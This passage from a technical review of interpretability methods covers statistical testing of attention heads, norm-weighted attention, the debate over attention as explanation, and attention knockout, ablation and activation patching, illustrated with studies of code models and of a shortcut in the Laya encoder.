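The average difference is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.017 to 0.043 if the analysis uses the pairs, and -0.42 to 0.48 if it treats the columns as two unrelated groups. The programs differ so much that the unpaired analysis can't detect a change that occurred in all four.

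The same applies to effect sizes. Cohen's d, which Rong and colleagues report for each head, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. In the table it is 0.12, but dividing by the standard deviation of the differences gives 3.7. Both are valid, but they measure different things, so researchers should state which one they used and also report the plain difference in attention mass.

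Successes and failures don't come in pairs, so Ehsani and colleagues compared them using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random success has a higher value than a random failure, minus the probability of the reverse. It ranges from -1 to 1, and a few extreme values can't dominate it.

### Testing many heads

A model with 28 layers of 16 heads has 448 heads. If none of them responds to the edit, testing each at a significance level of 0.05 will still produce about 22 positive results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this problem using an untrained BERT model with random weights. Many measurements of the model's internals correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected responses in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people.

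The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a head needs a p-value below 0.00011. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses weaker effects. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05k/448$, where $k$ is its rank, and accepts all heads up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted heads should be false positives.

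Heads in one model are not independent, and a permutation test accounts for this. Researchers swap the labels "original" and "edited" for a random half of the programs, using the same swap for all heads, and record the largest test statistic across heads. They repeat this a few thousand times and accept only heads whose statistic with the unswapped labels exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

Researchers can also choose a head on one set of programs and test it on another. If none of 448 heads has any effect, the largest difference among them will typically be about three standard errors, but that head's expected difference on new programs is zero. Because the test covers a single head chosen in advance, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. All versions of a program have to go into the same set, or the test set will contain versions of programs used to choose the head.

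*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* shows why correction alone is not enough. Its test of whether a head favours related tokens is a one-sided paired t-test, and these are the numbers of heads with a p-value below 0.01:

| Heads below 0.01 (Java / C and C++) | Control dependence | Control flow | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 144 heads | 65 / 93 | 129 / 141 | 133 / 115 |
| StarCoder, 1,920 heads | 0 / 0 | 1,372 / 1,844 | 1,253 / 1,892 |
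| CodeLlama, 960 heads | 0 / 0 | 423 / 830 | 100 / 977 |

The paper doesn't mention a correction for the number of heads. By chance, one would expect only one or two positive results for CodeBERT and 19 for StarCoder, so false positives explain few of these counts. (CodeLlama's 977 exceeds the total of 960 that the paper gives, so at least one of these two numbers is wrong.)

A head can pass this test without following the relation. Consecutive statements are usually connected by control flow, so a head that attends to nearby tokens will pass. The number of related tokens also affects the result if the test adds up their weights, as part of the paper's description suggests. When nearly all of a model's heads pass a test, or none do, a common cause such as token distance or the number of related tokens is more likely than hundreds of specialised heads.

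The study also used more than 10,000 inputs for CodeBERT but 100 for the larger models. With 10,000 pairs, an average difference of 0.023 standard deviations is enough for a p-value below 0.01, while with 100 pairs the difference must be about 0.24. The counts for CodeBERT and StarCoder therefore can't be compared, and they don't show how large any head's effect is.

The study also reports that many of the same heads pass on both datasets, and interprets this as attention patterns shared between programming languages. This overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. For control dependence in CodeBERT, 97% of the heads that passed on Java also passed on C and C++, compared with 65% expected by chance, which is good evidence of overlap beyond chance. For data dependence in CodeLlama, the figure was 81%, but a random selection of heads would have overlapped more, because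 nearly all of the model's heads passed on C and C++.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on the same model with random weights, which can reveal artefacts that survive every correction for multiple tests. Al Atiiq and colleagues' ranking would be a good candidate for this check. With random weights, most heads should attend fairly evenly, so if the flagged functions are longer than the cleared ones, the untrained model should also appear to have safety detectors.

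## Testing whether the attention matters to the output

A difference in attention mass can be statistically significant and still have no effect on the model's output. Attention mass doesn't measure how much information the head takes from the target, or whether any later layer uses it.

### What a weight leaves out

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector computed from the token it attends to, and adds up the results. Its output at marker $i$ is

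$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f$ combines the two learned matrices that turn this vector into the head's contribution. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed norm-weighted attention, which measures the length of each weighted vector:

$$\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

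In the ten-token example, the sink had a weight of 0.50 and the two target tokens had weights of 0.08 and 0.04. Suppose $f$ gives the sink a vector of length 0.1 and each target token a vector of length 2. The norm-weighted values are then 0.05 for the sink and 0.16 and 0.08 for the target tokens, so each target token contributes more than the sink despite its much smaller weight.

*Naturalness of Attention* applied this measure to CodeBERT in 2023, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The start and separator tokens had the highest average weights, but they contributed less than identifiers once the study included the vectors. It also repeated Wan and colleagues' syntax test. This is the precision of the best head in some of the layers, for Python:

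| Layer | Attention weights | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

For layer 10, the paper gives two conflicting pairs of numbers, each favouring a different measure. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the study rescaled the norm-weighted values to between 0 and 1 but kept the threshold of 0.3, which may select far fewer or far more token pairs than it does for the raw attention weights.

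Norm-weighted attention ignores the direction of the vectors. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not respond to the direction in which a head writes.

Blocking a marker's attention to its target tests only the direct route between them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a model for images and text in which information from one token reaches a later colon both directly and through the tokens in between. Blocking the colon's direct attention left 99.7% of answers intact, while blocking only the attention of the tokens in between left 90.6% intact. A researcher who tested only the direct route would conclude that the earlier token hardly mattered.

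### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The two best-known papers studied models with a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

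Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts it was between 0.05 and 0.14. Jain and Wallace also often found different weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" produced the same prediction. This makes it hard to claim that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste".

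They suspected the problem lay in the vectors below the attention layer. An LSTM's vector for one word can contain information about all the others, so attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word there. In a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, the correlation between attention and gradients (another measure of importance) rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the film reviews. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so this objection applies to them too.

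Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, detached from the parts of the model that normally compute them. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights are bound to give the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

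To make the test harder, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, although the attention differed less from the original than in the earlier experiment. The researchers then gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights did better on three of the four datasets and about equally well on the fourth, so they contained information about which words were useful.

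For two news datasets, equal attention weights worked almost as well as learned ones in the full model (0.960 compared with 0.964 on one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because attention that a model doesn't need can't explain its output. They accepted the low correlations that Jain and Wallace had found, and agreed that nobody should treat attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. In their terms, an explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it describes what the model did. A heat map that highlights the vulnerable line of a program is plausible but may not be faithful.

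The dispute has continued with transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and that the effective part of the attention matrix has a causal role in tasks that need context. In contrast, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five messages inserted into a model's context. The message that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only one that had an effect received less.

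To find out whether marker-to-target attention matters to the output, researchers have to change that attention without breaking the model.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout is the most direct test, because it removes only the connection in question:

1. Run the model normally and record the output, for example the score of the correct next token.
2. Choose the marker, the target, the heads and the layers.
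3. In those heads, set the score from marker to target to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero.
4. Run the model again and compare the outputs.
5. Repeat the test with control connections.

The remaining weights in the row still have to add up to one, so they all increase. In the `if`/`else` snippet, removing the weight of 0.46 on `if` multiplies the others by 1.85, and the weight of `else` on itself rises from 0.24 to 0.44. A change in the output could come from this extra attention rather than from the loss of attention to `if`. The knockout might also remove the attention sink, since `if` is the first token.

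A control connection of the same kind helps to separate these effects. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocked attention from a word for a cultural identity to an item associated with that identity. As a control, it blocked attention to the item from a second identity word not associated with it. In the earlier program with two `if` statements, the corresponding control would block attention from `else` to the inner `if`.

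If attention in several layers carries the same information from the target, blocking it in one layer may not change the output. Researchers therefore often block it across a window of layers, but the result then applies to the whole window, not to any single layer.

Percentage changes can mislead when comparing knockouts between models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the change in the answer's log probability relative to its original value, and warns that this exaggerates the effect for confident models. A fall from -0.1 to -0.2 is a 100% change, while a fall of the same size from -1.0 to -1.1 is only a 10% change.

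### Head ablation

Head ablation replaces a head's whole output, either with zeros or with the head's average output over many inputs. The average is usually better, because later layers are more likely to have received similar values in training. If the model then fails, it relied on something in that head's output.

Ablating a head can change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the target. A head that attends from `else` to `if` may have other functions at other tokens, and ablation removes those too. A head can also matter without attending to the target, for instance because it prepares the vectors that a later head uses. Conversely, if two heads have the same function, ablating only one may have no effect.

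### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of one run into another to find out where the model keeps a piece of information. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store its internal vectors. The prompt could be `size = 3` followed by `assert size ==`, which the model should complete with 3.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in the relevant token, here `size = 7`.
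3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the one from the clean run.

If the model now answers 3, the copied vector contained the information that decides the answer. The usual score is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for 3 and for 7. If $d$ is 4 in the clean run, -4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the restoration is 6/8, or 0.75. A high value shows where the information is, but not which head brought it there.

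Seemingly minor choices in activation patching can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared several variants, mostly on GPT-2. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a token's vector instead of swapping the token. In a test of factual knowledge, the most important layers stood out two to five times as much with noise as with swapping.

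In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads copy the missing name, "Mary". On clean prompts, 0.58 of these heads' attention went to that name. With noise, their attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead. They extend the warning to ablations and other interventions that put a model into states that did not occur in training.

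They also recommend measuring the difference between two scores rather than the probability of the right answer. In their corrupted runs this probability was already down to 0.03, so a head that works against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03, and one such head went undetected. Patching several layers together gave peaks up to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so they suggest starting with single layers. The researchers also missed most of the three heads that copy the name when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with almost every variant when they corrupted the first two names.

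### The Laya study

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of attention mass with interventions, although the model it studies doesn't process code. The model, Laya, is an encoder with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, for example "billing" and a sentence about which requests belong there. The study is especially relevant here because Laya computes each option's score at a marker token placed in front of the option.

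Laya should choose options by their descriptions, but it often chooses by their names. Khan and colleagues tested this with 951 synthetic questions in which they moved every name to another option's description. The released model chose the option with the correct name in 52.7% of cases and the one with the correct description in 29.8%. A version the researchers fine-tuned chose the option with the correct name in 58.8% of cases. Another version, whose training data included altered names, did so in 10.9%.

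Before measuring anything, they checked their code. On 48 questions, the modified model gave the same answers as the original, and its scores differed by at most 0.00006. Patching a layer with its own vectors changed nothing, and each row of every attention matrix added up to one. These checks don't test whether the code selected the right tokens, so the index checks described earlier are still necessary.

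They then blocked different connections in the fine-tuned model, using 320 of the questions. These are the results for layers 14 to 17 of 28:

| Blocked attention | Name shortcut | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text | 67.5% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
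| Marker to the question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Name to description | 71.9% | 89.7% |

The name shortcut depends on the attention from markers to names. On two sets of options that the researchers hadn't used to choose the layers, blocking this attention reduced the shortcut's rate from 75.0% to 19.4%. The markers also take information from the descriptions in these layers, and blocking that attention made the shortcut more common.

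The last column shows that a knockout can easily miss a connection. Blocking attention to the original names had almost no effect, because the descriptions led to the same answer. The effect appeared once the names and descriptions disagreed, so testing only ordinary questions would have made the names seem irrelevant. The equivalent test for code uses programs in which the target suggests a different answer from the rest of the context, such as a comment that contradicts the function below it.

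Activation patching pointed to the same layers. Khan and colleagues copied vectors from the run with the original names into the run with the moved names. Copying the marker vectors restored almost nothing up to layer 12, but 0.90 of the difference at layer 16 on the options used to choose the layers. Copying the name vectors restored 0.93 at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and nothing by layer 24, because the information had already reached the markers by then.

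Attention mass alone would have been a less accurate guide to what caused the shortcut. The markers' attention to their own names was highest in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20, but blocking it in the first eight layers changed the shortcut rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the high mass in layers 5 and 6 contributed little. In the version trained with altered names, this attention was distributed across layers in almost the same way (a rank correlation of 0.96), although that model rarely took the shortcut. When the researchers blocked its attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, its shortcut rate rose from 11.2% to 55.9%, which shows that it still used the names but the descriptions usually outweighed them.

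Across windows of four layers, the attention mass on the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. This is weak evidence, because there were only 13 windows and neighbouring ones shared two layers. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's attention mass on the names and the effect of ablating that head was 0.01.

These two correlations come from different experiments. For the windows, the researchers blocked only the attention from markers to names and counted how often the model took the shortcut. For the heads, they replaced each head's whole output at every token and measured the gap between two scores. They didn't test blocking a single head's attention to the names, so the 0.01 correlation doesn't show that attention mass fails to predict the effect of doing so.

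The correlation also obscures a pattern among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Only 21 of the 448 heads gave more than 30% of their attention to the names, so about one of them would be in this group by chance, yet four were. But the head with the most attention to the names, at 74.8%, was not in the group, and the head with the second-largest effect gave the names almost no attention. That head may affect the output through tokens other than the markers.

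No single head was responsible for the shortcut. Ablating the most influential head reduced it by 8.8 percentage points. Ablating the top ten reduced it from 75.0% to 66.9% on options not used to select those heads. Ablating the top 80 reduced it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell from 90.3% to 41.9%, so these heads clearly affected more than the shortcut.

Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions before the experiments, and nine failed. They wrongly expected the markers to use the names in the first eight layers, and the ten most important heads to account for at least half of the total effect (they accounted for 29%). The high attention mass in layers 5 and 6 would have seemed to confirm the prediction about the first eight layers. No third party recorded the predictions, but researchers have little reason to invent failed predictions.

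One of the nine tests gave a null result that is uninformative because the intervention may have been too weak to have an effect. The researchers tried to erase the information about the names from the marker vectors, but the edit changed the scores less than a random edit did.

The study covers one family of encoders, short inputs (101 tokens on average) and questions that language models wrote and labelled. Its numerical and layer-specific results don't carry over to code models, but its design does.

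### Information on neighbouring tokens

In one Laya experiment, blocking the markers' attention to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%, even though the questions are about that text. The markers probably got the information from the names and descriptions, which had attended to the text. Two extra layers after the encoder could also have supplied it, but skipping them reduced accuracy only to 89.4%. The researchers tested blocking the attention and skipping the layers separately, so they didn't completely rule out the extra layers as the source.

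A similar transfer can happen over a distance of a single token. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave general language models lists of objects in boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the medicine in?" They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, and measured accuracy:

| Blocked attention from the last token | Accuracy |
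|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| To the queried object | 37% |
| To the token after it | about 97% |
| To both | 8% |

Blocking the following token alone caused a drop of one percentage point, but adding it to the first knockout caused a further drop of 29 points. The model had apparently copied some of the information about "medicine" to the next token as a backup. Testing each token separately would not have revealed this.

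The effect of blocking attention also depended on word order. When the answer was the first item in its pair, the model had to use information passed from the earlier mention of the question's object to its mention in the question, and blocking this attention reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy stayed at 90% even when attention from the question's object to all the listed objects and boxes was blocked in every layer. A knockout result for one word order may therefore not hold for another.

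In code, the neighbour could be the colon after a condition, the bracket after a function name or the newline after a statement. Researchers can extend the target one token at a time and test the added tokens both alone and together with the original target. They should report the two results separately, since the larger target also has a larger key share. The Laya knockouts similarly included the colon after each name as part of the name.

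### Removing parts of the input

Some researchers remove part of the input, measure how the output changes and call the result attention. Ehsani and colleagues did this with 319 bug reports. They divided each report into up to six sections, such as the bug description and the version information, and gave the model the report together with the faulty function. They then removed different combinations of sections, had the model write a new repair each time, and measured how much it differed from the original repair. They used Kernel SHAP to estimate each section's contribution from these differences, and rescaled the contributions within each report to add up to 100.

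In all three models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B), the bug description had higher scores in successful repairs, with a Cliff's delta of 0.50 to 0.54. Version information had higher scores in failures, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for gpt-oss-20b.

For Qwen3-32B, they also removed smaller components one at a time, such as a single sentence or a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error). The repair depended on several components in 117 reports and on one in 138, while in 64 no removal changed it. The odds ratio for a successful repair was 2.07 when it depended on several components and 0.40 when it depended on one, and adjusting for bug difficulty hardly changed either figure. Four developers also rated the sections of 100 reports by importance. The scores agreed better with the developers' ratings when the repair was successful,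 with an average rank correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.34 for failures.

These scores can differ from attention weights. For example, if both the description and the stack trace mention a `TypeError`, removing either one may leave the repair unchanged, so both get a low score even though the model may attend strongly to both. Ehsani and colleagues call the 64 reports in which no removal changed the repair "no-attention" cases. But the model still attended to some tokens in those runs, perhaps those in the faulty function, which the researchers never removed.

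Removing a section also shortens the prompt and shifts all later tokens, which can change the repair for reasons unrelated to the section's content. As with Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues' token categories, rescaling to 100 makes each score depend on which other sections the report contains. This effect could be large, because the six types of section occur 750 times in the 319 reports, an average of fewer than 2.5 per report.

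Removing a section of the input has advantages over measuring attention weights. It works with models whose internals are not public, and it captures the section's influence through every head, layer and intermediate token, which is often closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model used some information. But it doesn't show which route the information took to the output, so a high score for a comment doesn't imply that any particular marker attended to it.

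Researchers with access to the model can combine the two approaches. In a standard decoder, information moves between tokens only through attention, so if a knockout stops all later tokens from attending to a comment in every head and layer, replacing the comment with another of the same length should leave the output unchanged. If the output still changes, the knockout code has an error. Once the code passes this test, researchers can restrict the knockout to one marker or a few layers and measure how much of the comment's effect disappears.
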